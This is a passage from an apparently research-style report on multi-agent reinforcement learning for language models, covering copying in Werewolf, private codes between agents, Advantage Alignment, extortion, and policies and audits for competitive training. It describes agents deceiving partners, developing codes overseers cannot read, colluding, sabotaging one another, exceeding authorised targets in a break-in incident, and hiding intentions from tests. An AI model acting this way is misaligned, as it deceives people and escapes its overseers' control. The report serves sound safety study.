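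Copying helped both sides. In one game of Werewolf, the Seer said it seemed suspicious that two players were pushing to target Shirley. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated this almost word for word, and all four then voted out a werewolf. In Chameleon, where one player doesn't know the secret word, the model in that role copied another player's clue and then an accusation, and the group voted out someone innocent.

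These speeches are readable but misleading about how much support a claim has. Four villagers seem to have reached the same suspicion independently, when three of them are only repeating the Seer. Their speeches now function as something like votes, which is a mild form of functional drift. This drift did not hurt the team's results. After 180 updates, when 43 per cent of speeches were near-copies, the model won 81 per cent of games of the kinds it had trained on, up from 57 per cent before RL.

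The later fall in copying may depend on long training. In ten further runs with a lighter training recipe, near-copies made up 45 to 59 per cent of speeches at the end. Those runs stopped after about as many games as the main run had played by update 120, when its copying peaked. Stock phrases, such as "I'm leaning toward" followed by a name, also became more common as the main run went on. The share of speeches that reused a template from another deal doubled from 9 to 18 per cent in the training games, but stayed below 2 per cent in unfamiliar ones.

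Self-play failed more completely. It collapsed near the ninetieth update, when the model was writing until it reached the length limit, and restarting the run did not help. He and colleagues already calculated advantages separately for each team, so role-specific baselines, which had protected written reasoning in SPIRAL, were not enough to prevent this collapse. All twelve runs that trained the model in one seat, with frozen teammates and a frozen opponent, finished without collapsing. This supports Facebook's choice to freeze one negotiator. But a learning partner doesn't always cause collapse, since a model that controlled a whole team was still winning 80 per cent of its training games after 180 updates.

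Piche and colleagues had a similar failure when they tried Advantage Alignment on another model, Olmo3 7B Instruct, with the prompt and training settings they had chosen for Qwen. After about 400 training steps, the model's choice of words became much more random, and all three runs ended in malformed output. Olmo might have stayed readable with better settings, so these runs are weak evidence on whether mixed-motive games cause drift.

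The researchers traced the drift in their failed Qwen runs to a mismatch between two parts of the training system. The part that generates text and the part that calculates updates to the model had begun to assign different probabilities to the same words. The resulting updates made the model worse, and it often stopped following the required format. The system then had to prompt it again, which slowed training further.

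Breakdown of this kind is easy to notice, because scores fall or the program can't read the model's answers. An efficient private code would leave scores high, so developers would have to look for it. They could, for example, give the messages to a newcomer, such as the original copy of the model or a person who knows the rules. If the trained partner responds correctly 90 per cent of the time and the newcomer does nearly as well, the messages are still readable. If the newcomer manages only 50 per cent, the pair has developed a code. If both manage only 50 per cent, the language has probably broken down.

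### Would rivals develop a code?

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have no reason to share a code, because a listener loses nothing by ignoring cheap talk (messages that don't directly affect the payoffs). Partners who share a reward both gain from any shorthand that reduces mistakes or saves time. Two-player competition should therefore be less likely than cooperation to produce a private code. But it doesn't preserve ordinary English. If the listener ignores every message, a garbled sentence earns as much reward as a clear one, so only a penalty for drifting from ordinary English keeps the messages readable.

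Competition between teams is riskier. In Werewolf, the wolves share a reward and have to speak in front of the players they need to fool, so a signal only they understood would be especially valuable. In self-play, the same network also plays the villagers and could learn to recognise the signal, which makes it hard to keep secret within the game. A person reading the transcript would not have the advantage of having played both sides. If the wolves and villagers were separate models, the villagers might not understand the signal either.

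Cooperative training doesn't always produce a private code. In Trust-and-Split, neither player can tell from its own hand who should get the coins, so without useful messages the two can average at most 55 points a round between them. Piche and colleagues paired agents trained to maximise the joint score with agents trained separately using Advantage Alignment. Together they averaged 82.0 points, close to the 83.2 that two Advantage Alignment agents earned with each other. The agents could evidently understand partners they had never trained with, which a code private to one pair should have prevented. All the agents started from the same Qwen model, though, so people might understand their messages less well than these partners did.

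Nobody has yet compared cooperative and competitive training by changing only whether the partners' rewards agree or conflict. The severe drift in Lee and colleagues' translation game came from cooperative training, the drift in Facebook's experiment came from partly competitive bargaining, and the collapse in He and colleagues' study came from a contest between teams. Both sides were learning in all three cases, which looks like a more important risk factor than rivalry. Readable messages don't guarantee good behaviour, as the message boards of 2026 showed.

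A model's private reasoning has to be checked separately from its messages, because no partner reads it. A debate judge who has to follow the argument gives the debaters a reason to speak clearly, but not to think in clear English. A frozen partner doesn't help with this either. Developers could test the reasoning by giving it to a copy of the model from before the training and asking what move should come next. If the copy gets this wrong more and more often while the trained model keeps winning, the trained model's written reasoning no longer explains its moves, even if its messages to the other players are still in good English.

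## Reward designs that produce cooperation

The simplest way to get agents to cooperate in a mixed-motive game is to reward each of them for the players' combined points. In the Trust-and-Split game of Piche and colleagues, this raised each agent's average from 27.5 points a round to 49.9. But when an agent trained this way played a selfish agent, it got 17.5 points and the selfish agent got 50.6. It is harder to train agents that cooperate with each other and can still protect their own interests.

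### Adding the scores together

The weakness comes from rewarding an agent for the two players' total points. In the prisoner's dilemma that Piche and colleagues used, two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing. Cooperating therefore raises the total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. The agent should cooperate with everyone, and it gains more from doing so when its partner defects.

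The same thing happened in Trust-and-Split. The exploited cooperator and its selfish partner earned a combined 68.1 points a round, compared with 55 for two selfish agents. Because the cooperator had been trained on the combined score, being exploited counted as a better result than fighting back.

Agents may not need to share everything. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each of *n* agents keep a fraction *s* of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

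new reward = *s* × own reward + (1 − *s*) × average reward of the others

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5*s* by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if *s* is below 0.6. Facing a defector, it gets 5(1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it prefers to cooperate if *s* is below 0.8. The agent can therefore keep more than half its own reward and still cooperate, but it is easy to exploit because it also cooperates with defectors.

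Willis and colleagues measured how much reward sharing agents need to cooperate in a more complicated game. Small neural networks picked apples in an orchard where fruit grows back faster when more of it remains, and a stripped patch never recovers. Groups of two to four preserved the orchard without sharing rewards, but larger groups stripped it. The researchers then made a group of seven share increasing portions of their rewards. The group's total reward was 208 when each agent kept 46 per cent of its own reward and 295 at 33 per cent, then jumped to 540 at 29 per cent. At 29 per cent, each agent still valued an apple it picked two and a half times as much as one picked by any other agent.

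How much reward players must give up can also depend on who shares with whom. In one three-player dilemma in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), players had to give up two fifths of their rewards if everyone shared equally, but only a quarter if transfers could be unequal.

All these schemes need either someone who can set every player's reward or a contract that binds every player. A developer can arrange this among its own agents but can't make another company's agent share its reward.

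### Crediting an agent for repaying its partner

Advantage Alignment keeps each agent's reward the same but changes how training credits its actions. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) derives the method by assuming that the partner is learning to increase its own reward and that it chooses higher-reward actions more often. Under these assumptions, an agent can influence what its partner learns. If the agent is generous after rounds that went well for it, the partner's actions in those rounds bring the partner more reward, so it learns to take them more often.

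Let *A*ₜ be the agent's advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ the partner's. The credit for the agent's move in that round is

*C*ₜ = *A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ (γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹*A*₁)

- *A*ₜ is the ordinary RL credit. It measures how well the agent did from this round onwards, compared with other games that had the same deal.
- *B*ₜ measures the same thing for the partner, so it is positive if the round turned out well for the partner.
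- The bracket adds up the agent's own earlier advantages. Recent rounds count for more, because γ is slightly less than 1.
- β sets the strength of the extra term. If β is zero, only ordinary RL remains.

In the first round of a two-round game with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket is empty, so the agent gets ordinary credit. Suppose the partner is generous in that round and the agent's advantage is +2. In the second round, the agent leaves the coins to its partner, which gives the agent an advantage of −1 and the partner +3. The credit for this move is −1 + 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = +3.86, so training reinforces a move that ordinary RL would discourage. If the agent's first-round advantage were −2 instead, the credit for the same move would be −5.86.

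| Agent's first round | Agent's second move | Ordinary credit | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+2) | Helps the partner (−1 for itself, +3 for the partner) | −1 | +3.86 |
| Good (+2) | Takes from the partner (+1, −3) | +1 | −3.86 |
| Bad (−2) | Helps the partner (−1, +3) | −1 | −5.86 |
| Bad (−2) | Takes from the partner (+1, −3) | +1 | +5.86 |

The agent learns to repay good treatment and retaliate against bad. In Duque and colleagues' experiments, small networks playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to larger groups, with one extra term for each of the other players.

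In the example, training reinforces the favour even though the second round is the last and the partner can never return it. This helps to explain how Advantage Alignment could produce cooperation in games of exactly ten rounds, where purely self-interested players should defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier one.

### How well it worked on language models

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment eight times on each of their three games. In Trust-and-Split, the agents averaged 41.6 points with each other, compared with 49.9 for pure cooperators. Against selfish agents, they averaged 26.2 points, slightly less than their opponents' 30.0. In one game, an agent took the coins after its partner had been greedy, then went back to cooperating two rounds later, once its partner had done so.

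On these scores, a self-interested agent's best strategy depends on its partner. Against a pure cooperator, a selfish agent earned 50.6 points, slightly more than another cooperator would. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a selfish agent earned only 30.0, while one that played the same way as its partner earned 41.6. Piche and colleagues confirmed this by training a new agent, rewarded only for its own points, against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, and it learned to cooperate. The same training against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B had produced an agent that misled its partner, so the difference came from how the partner responded.

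Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce reliable cooperation in the two harder games.

The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, with three runs for each version. The table shows the average points that agents earned with copies of themselves:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items without talk | Trust-and-Split |
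|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of older copies | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison between games with the same deal | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, the agents became greedy in every game. The other two parts each mattered mainly in one game. Playing against older copies of themselves kept the agents from all becoming greedy in the item-division game, and comparing games with the same deal reduced the noise from hidden hands in Trust-and-Split.

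Even with the full method, two of eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greed. Both suffered from the mismatch between text generation and training described in the previous section. Duque and colleagues proved that the extra term has no effect when both agents are already at a Nash equilibrium, such as constant mutual defection, so a run that has gone wrong might not recover.

A large β can cause a different failure, rewarding agents for mutual harm. The extra term multiplies the agent's past advantages by the partner's present one, so the product is positive when both are negative. In the worked example, the highest credit went to an agent that had done badly and then hurt its partner. Piche and colleagues found that if β is too large, agents can raise the extra term by doing badly themselves, so they chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greed.

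Training also needs the partner's advantages at every update, although the finished agent does not. A company has these when it trains both agents, but not when the partner belongs to someone else. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, avoided this by having one network learn how to update another from the agent's own experience. Their agents ranked first in a tournament of small games against established methods. But while the network was learning the rule, the researchers scored games between two copies by the average of both players' results, so this earlier stage still used a shared reward.

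### Varied opponents and ordinary rewards

Agents rewarded only for their own points can also learn to cooperate if they practise against enough different players. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple programs, without being told which opponent it was facing. Five random numbers set each program's chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round.

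Cooperation emerged in a roundabout way:

1. With so many different programs to play, an agent does best by working out its opponent's strategy during the game and switching to the best reply.
2. An agent that adapts like this is open to extortion. Its opponent can cooperate just often enough to make cooperation the best reply, while keeping the larger share of the points.
3. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and training reinforces the change.

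Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. One agent trained against an opponent whose weights were frozen but which could still adapt. The agent averaged about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point each player gets when both cooperate. When two extorters then trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation, though with one of the two learning algorithms some pairs later went back to defecting. The agents ended up defecting if the researchers removed the simple programs or told the agent whom it was playing.

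VentureBeat described this as a method for training language-model agents, but the agents in the paper were small networks that chose between two moves and exchanged no words. Alexander Meulemans, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect with GRPO and a pool of models that differ in their prompts or fine-tuning. That is plausible but untested. In Piche and colleagues' experiments, a buffer of older copies of the model did not prevent greedy play without the Advantage Alignment term, although copies of one model are much less varied than random programs.

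The method also teaches agents extortion as a step toward cooperation. Two agents that can extort each other reach a fair result, but the frozen opponent in the second step, which adapted without resisting, did not get one. A varied pool may also make skill at deceiving opponents generalize, as He and colleagues suggested. Developers who use such a pool should therefore test how the finished agent treats partners that give in.

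### Moral rewards and whether they carry over

Another approach is to write a moral rule into the reward. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma2-2b, a very small open model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The deontological (duty-based) reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points, the same summed reward described at the start of this section. Training with moral rewards could also make a model unlearn selfish play it had learned from being rewarded for its own points.

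Some of this behaviour carried over to four other games with the same simple structure. But the utilitarian model cooperated in every game, as though it had learned to repeat that action rather than pursue a utilitarian goal, and the models behaved differently when the researchers swapped the labels on the actions. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the models had learned anything general.

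*Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning a language model only on numerical games, with no moral language in them, reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35 per cent. The reduction occurred only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common fund, and not after training on two-player reciprocity games. The difficulty of the training game also had to suit the model's ability.

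If that result holds up, the prisoner's dilemma is a poor choice for teaching general cooperation, even though most of the research uses it. One possible reason is that a model playing a single partner can learn to return favours, while a model paying into a common fund has to consider people who may never repay it. The result also matters for the argument over competition. It shows that a disposition learned in a game about numbers can spread to unrelated tasks, so selfishness might spread in the same way as kindness.

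### Taking away the reward for spite

Spite needs a different remedy, because an agent may learn to be spiteful when training rewards it for beating rivals. Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their absolute performance, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks.

In the earlier example, A could harm B, changing their scores from 5 each to 4 for A and 2 for B. This raised A's reward only when training rewarded A's lead over B, so rewarding A's absolute score removes the incentive.

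Suppose developers keep the relative score but add a share *w* of B's points to A's reward:

- leaving B alone: 5 − 5 + 5*w* = 5*w*
- harming B: 4 − 2 + 2*w* = 2 + 2*w*

Harming B earns more reward than leaving B alone until *w* reaches 2/3, where 5*w* equals 2 + 2*w*. A small share leaves the incentive to harm B largely intact. At *w* = 0.1, harming B is worth 2.2 and leaving B alone is worth 0.5.

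Adding a small share of the other agent's score is more useful with absolute scoring, which deters an agent from causing harm only when doing so lowers its own score. If A could gain 1 point by making B lose 4, a reward based only on A's score would favour doing it, but with any share of B's score above a quarter, it would reduce A's total reward.

In a zero-sum game, giving each player a small share of the other's reward doesn't change which choices are best. If B's reward is always minus A's, giving A a tenth of B's reward turns a win from +1 into +0.9 and a loss from −1 into −0.9. Standard GRPO removes this change in size because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. To encourage cooperation, developers have to change what the game rewards. For example, SPIRAL's negotiation game declares one trader the winner, but it could instead reward each trader according to the value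 of the goods it ends up with.

Macé and colleagues would replace zero-sum games with other tasks only where those tasks teach the same abilities. The MARSHAL results with Hanabi, a cooperative game, suggest that this is sometimes possible. Macé and colleagues would keep zero-sum games for safety methods that need an adversary, such as debate, but would remove games like chicken. They would also search for situations that provoke a model into conflict, so that training can penalise spiteful responses.

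Macé and colleagues proposed these ideas but did not test them. One difficulty is telling spite from fair punishment, since an agent that never retaliates invites exploitation. An Advantage Alignment agent that takes all the coins after a bad round could look spiteful in a transcript that leaves out the earlier round. A better test is whether it keeps punishing once the partner starts cooperating again, or when nobody could learn from the punishment. Macé and colleagues also considered whether a less spiteful AI would get worse deals from its rivals. They expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals often can't see an agent's preferences.

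### Cooperation with whom, and why

An agent trained on summed rewards helps partners that can't retaliate, but selfish agents exploit it. An Advantage Alignment agent resists selfish agents but exploits partners that always cooperate. In the game of dividing items, it scored 134 against a program that always cooperated, which scored 102.7. Two Advantage Alignment agents playing each other averaged 109.8 each. In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agent scored 44.9 and the always-cooperating program scored 37.1.

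Someone who relies on an assistant, checks little of its work and can't punish it is more like the pushover than like an equal partner. Reciprocity may therefore be a good rule between companies' agents but a poor one between a model and its users. Piche and colleagues tested their agents only on the three games, so it isn't known whether the habit would carry over to other settings.

Cooperation can also harm outsiders, as with the bidders who agreed to cheat a seller. VentureBeat illustrates mutual defection with two pricing programs that keep undercutting each other, which hurts the businesses that run them but benefits their customers. Suppose two sellers earn 3 each if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low one, and customers lose 5 when prices are high. A reward for the sellers' combined profit favours high prices, 6 to 2. If the reward also subtracts the customers'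 loss, it favours low prices, 2 to 1. The fairness of a summed reward therefore depends on whose interests it includes, and Advantage Alignment includes only those of the players.

It is also unclear whether a model that cooperates for reward has come to value cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated nearly all the time in a prisoner's dilemma whose options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models played a noisy mixture of the two. Much of the apparent goodwill was therefore a response to the options' names. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, even though the prompt made the moral issue explicit.

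Training affects how cooperative a model is. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models played competitive games similarly but differed 48-fold in how much they cooperated. The company that trained a model explained more of this difference than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. But a high rate of cooperation could come from concern for the partner, expecting cooperation in return, or a habit tied to familiar words.

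Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of Trust-and-Split at a time. They could give the coins and hands unfamiliar names, pair the model with a partner that can't retaliate, or tell the model before the last round that its partner will never learn what it did. A model that cares about its partner's result should still leave the coins to whoever values them more. A model that expects repayment should stop when repayment becomes impossible, and one that has learned only a verbal habit should stop when the names change.

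## Whether developers should keep competitive training out of general-purpose models

A developer could probably leave contests such as Werewolf out of a general-purpose model's training without losing much, but a broad ban on competition would also remove debate and some training against attackers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a policy on this, and no regulator is known to have taken a position. The closest thing to a policy is a recommendation from Macé and colleagues to replace zero-sum games where other tasks teach the same abilities. They add that someone would have to show that such changes don't leave a developer's models significantly behind its rivals', and that the importance of the problem depends on how companies train their models.

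### What is known of current practice

Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic published about multi-agent systems in 2026 concerns teams with a shared goal. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 Anthropic agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led and 999 helped, claiming tasks and sharing notes through a database. The agents had no opponents, and the post explains how Anthropic ran the team, not how it trained the model.

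Companies use teams of agents mainly to save time. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that models answer better when they think for longer. But nobody wants to wait three years for a reply, he said, so many agents work in parallel. OpenAI used 10,000 of them to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. According to 许's Chinese account of the same interview, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, Brown gave the multi-agent set-up at most 10 per cent of the credit and the strength of the underlying model the rest.

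Developers have disclosed less about training. OpenAI has disclosed that it trains models to divide work among cooperating agents, and that it trained a separate attacker against defenders and then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained Claude to resist hostile agents and dropped that training from a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, announcing its September 2026 model, credits progress in pre-training, RL and alignment but doesn't specify whether any of the RL set models against each other. Astra's results therefore can't show how far a model can get without training against other models.

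In an earlier interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Brown discusses his team's research on both cooperation and competition. This hints at wider interest, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI trained any released model.

### What a developer would give up

Nobody has published a measurement of what competitive training adds to a leading model. The best estimate comes from Li and colleagues' work on a model with 4 billion parameters. If a developer had trained that model to imitate solutions to ordinary problems instead of games, and had not replaced self-play with anything else, it would have scored 4.1 points lower on Li and colleagues' tests. Reinforcement learning on problems the model solves alone might have recovered some or all of those points.

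Developers' choices also suggest that general-purpose models lose little without competitive training. Skild AI, a robotics company that wants to revive self-play, concedes in *Physical Self-Play* (2026) that the method lost momentum when RL with automatically checked answers proved simpler. Skild argues that models trained on human data can't exceed human ability without something like self-play. That may be true of soccer, but in mathematics a program can check a proof that no person has found, so a model can earn reward for going beyond its human examples without an opponent.

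Negotiation and persuasion have no such checker, and developers would give up more by avoiding competitive training there. But these are also the tasks where a model can gain most by misleading someone.

A model that never trained with agents whose interests differ from its own might handle such agents badly after release. In experiments from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another. Agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and replies, but have trouble when the others are long-lived peers with their own goals. The experiments tested existing models, so they show that models need to improve at this, but not that competitive training would help.

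### Five possible policies

The most cautious policy is to avoid competitive training. It doesn't depend on honesty tests that a capable model might see through. But it would remove the attackers and critics that find faults fixed tests miss, and it would leave in place the training that teaches models to flatter users and fool graders. It probably wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either, if OpenAI is right that the agents' habit of secret communication grew out of cooperative training. According to 许, Brown blamed the break-in on the models' values rather than the number of agents. Brown also warned that agents that cooperate well can pursue a wrong reward together.

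Confining competition to specialised models would keep many of its benefits. Skild trained a simulated robot to play soccer against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. It could barely walk at first, and its opponents improved as it did. Such a robot may learn to feint past a defender, but its model isn't also used to answer people's medical questions. OpenAI's attacker follows the same principle, because GPT-5.6 learned from the attacks but wasn't rewarded for inventing them.

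What a specialist model learns from competitive training can still reach a general-purpose model. A developer could train a specialist to win at Werewolf, then have the general-purpose model imitate its best games. Similarly, He and colleagues began by having their model imitate winning turns from stronger models. The boundary between specialised and general models is also unclear. Skild's soccer player builds on a model meant for a wide range of physical tasks, and the company sees self-play as a later stage of training for such models. Even so, confining training on hidden-role games to specialists seems worthwhile, because its measured benefits to a general-purpose model are small, provided the developer also keeps the specialist's transcripts out of the general model's training.

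A third possibility is to use competition early and finish with simpler tasks. Whether this helps depends on which of Macé and colleagues' two accounts of training is right. If only the final objective matters, competition does the most harm at the end, so moving it earlier would help. But if early motives become lasting goals, competition does the most harm at the start, and a developer who uses it at all should leave it until late.

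The evidence from language models doesn't favour either order. Betley and colleagues changed a finished model's character with a small set of examples, so a little competition at the end could matter. Dubiński and colleagues could not fully reverse such a change with later training, so habits from an earlier stage can last too. Ngo's comments in *Multi-agent safety* are more pessimistic about late correction. He compared a brief final stage of training to the 10,000 years of civilisation, which are far less than 1 per cent of the time since the first mammals, so he thought that even "99 per cent of the way through training" understated how late that stage comes.

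The choice of final tasks may matter more than the order. A model solving a mathematics problem with an exact answer has nobody to mislead, so an honest model and a deceptive one earn the same score, and training favors neither. The final tasks can correct a competitive habit only if the habit lowers the model's reward. For example, a developer could include some impossible programming tasks and reward admitting failure more than falsely reporting success. For the same reason, Ngo wanted the instructions in his simulated world to conflict often with the agents' existing motives.

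Researchers could test whether the order of training matters by training three copies of a model on the same contests and the same tasks that reward admitting failure. One copy would train on the contests first, another would train on them last, and the third would alternate between contests and tasks.

A more permissive policy would allow competition under three conditions: the prompt declares the game, rewards depend on absolute scores, and the developer tests honesty before and after. This addresses some worries about how contests could do harm, and it keeps the training data. But absolute scoring makes no difference in a strictly zero-sum game, where a player can raise its own score only by lowering the other's. Declaring the game may also fail to remove a habit and only confine it to prompts that resemble the game. The policy therefore depends heavily on the honesty tests, and Brown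 thinks models are getting better at recognising tests. According to 许, Brown also warned that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning may teach it to hide them.

The last policy is to use competition freely until someone shows that it does harm. Its supporters can point to gains in reasoning, to He and colleagues' finding of no clear change in truthfulness, and to models that learned to cheat without becoming malicious in general. However, neither the harm nor an advantage over solitary RL has been proven, and honesty results from one small model may not hold for a much larger one.

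### What a ban would cover

A rule's wording determines which safety methods it allows. The table compares three possible rules. "Opposed rewards" means that one agent can earn more by making another earn less.

| Training | No opposed rewards in any model | No opposed rewards in the released model | No reward to the released model for misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe against itself | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
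| Werewolf in every role | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Werewolf, only finding the hidden players | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Debate with one network in both roles | Banned | Banned | Banned if false criticism can win |
| Learning from a separate attacker's saved attacks | Banned, if the attacker trained against defenders | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sales pitches that a simulated audience chooses between | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if false claims can win |

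The broadest rule would ban training on tic-tac-toe but permit El and Zou's sales training, even though the sales training made models less honest in most cases and nobody has shown that tic-tac-toe does. It would also stop developers from training attackers against live defenders. OpenAI used its latest internal attackers to test how well GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), so the ban could weaken the testing of released models as well as their training.

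The rule against rewarding deception fits the concern better, but it is harder to apply. Somebody has to decide whether a false statement could win, which depends on how well the opponent, judge or audience checks claims. The rule would also prohibit some safety research, such as the prover-verifier games that OpenAI published in 2024, because one role earns reward for passing off wrong solutions as correct. A developer could keep the method by giving that role to a separate model that it never releases. Debate could work the same way, with a separate critic, though running two networks would cost more and nobody knows how well the solver would learn.

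### Whether rivals would follow and outsiders could check

A company that gives up competitive training can't make its rivals do the same. If the training adds little, rivals lose little by giving it up too, but if it adds a lot, each has a reason to continue while the others stop. Better measurements of the benefit would therefore help developers judge both whether an agreement is worth having and whether it could last. Changes that sacrifice little should be the easiest to agree on, and replacing Werewolf games with finished transcripts that have known answers might be one.

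No rule against competitive training would reach everyone who can train a small model. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide to training small models to work in teams, includes an example training run that takes about five hours on two specialised chips and costs roughly $50. The example is cooperative, but a small competitive run could use the same equipment. A rule would be more practical for the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models.

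Even those companies might adopt competitive rewards without meaning to. In *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, written for an investment firm, Virani (2026) argues that developers who train many agents together may eventually need opponent shaping to deal with competition between them. Suppose a team earns 10 points and the developer divides them according to each agent's contribution. Once the team's result is fixed, an agent can gain a point only if a teammate loses one, so it has a reason to exaggerate its own work. Anyone checking for competitive training would have to look at how the developer assigns points to each agent, because "teamwork" could describe either a shared reward or a divided one.

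An outsider could not determine whether a model was trained on contests by examining the finished model. A deceptive model may have learned to deceive from a careless grader, and a model that trained on contests may answer honestly in tests. An auditor would need the list of training tasks, the code that calculates rewards, a sample of transcripts and a record of computing power used. If a company's RL used 100 units of computing power and the listed tasks account for 88, the auditor can ask what the other 12 were used for.

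This kind of accounting would catch competitive training on the scale of OpenAI's attacker, but it could easily miss a small amount. The cost of a training set as small as Betley and colleagues' would be too small to notice in a large company's accounts. Auditors would have to combine the records with tests of behaviour, and they would still rely on the company to hand over complete records.

### What a system card could report

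A system card is a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about one page to data and training and more than twenty to alignment. It includes tests of whether the model deceives users about code or a broken search tool, and whether agents communicate when they shouldn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test for "blocker deception", which checks whether a model admits that something stopped its work. Developers could therefore extend tests they already run and connect the results to how they trained the model.

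| Item | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Share of training | The percentage of RL text from tasks with opposed rewards |
| Opponents | Whether they were copies, frozen models or learning models, and whether they could check claims |
| Use of deception | Whether misleading someone could earn reward, and what the prompt permitted |
| Change in honesty | Rates of lies and omissions before and after, compared with a copy trained without rivals |

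If a model wrote 600 billion tokens (pieces of text) during RL, including 12 billion in negotiation and 6 billion in debate, the share is 18/600, or 3 per cent. Developers should classify tasks by their payoff rules, not by the resulting scores. In each round of Trust-and-Split, for example, two perfect cooperators score 100 and 0, which looks like total conflict even though both are doing what is best for the pair. The share alone is a poor guide to danger, because a small amount of training can have a large effect, so the card also needs the other three items.

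Comparing one released model with the next doesn't isolate the effect of competition. In a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is close to the measure of power-seeking that earlier studies lacked, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which part of training was responsible.

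A developer could instead copy the model just before the competitive stage and give the copy the same amount of RL on tasks it does alone. Suppose the model misleads users in 4 per cent of conversations before this stage, and afterwards the competitive version misleads them in 9 per cent and the copy in 7 per cent. Competition would then account for only 2 points of the 5-point increase. With 2,500 test conversations for each version, the 95 per cent interval for that 2-point difference would run from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. With 500 each, it would include zero. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs, which a developer could measure with less compute on smaller models.

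If contests make up 3 per cent of RL and come in a single block, training a comparison copy without them adds only about 3 per cent to the compute used for RL. If they are spread throughout, the developer has to repeat all of RL to make a fair comparison. This is a practical reason to keep competitive training in its own stage, whichever order of stages turns out to be safer.

Low rates of deception still matter when many agents work together. According to 许, Brown thinks the rate of cheating or scheming in alignment tests should be close to zero and that 1 per cent is too high. In a team of 1,000 agents like Anthropic's, 1 per cent would be about ten agents, and the DeepMind mathematics experiment showed that one agent's trick can spread quickly. Developers should also publish how often the model appeared to recognise the honesty tests, because a model that recognises them more often after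 training may look more honest without having become more honest.

Companies may object that publishing a full list of opponents and games would reveal their training methods to rivals. They could instead publish the share of training that is competitive, the types of opponent and the results of honesty tests, and show the individual tasks and reward code only to an auditor.
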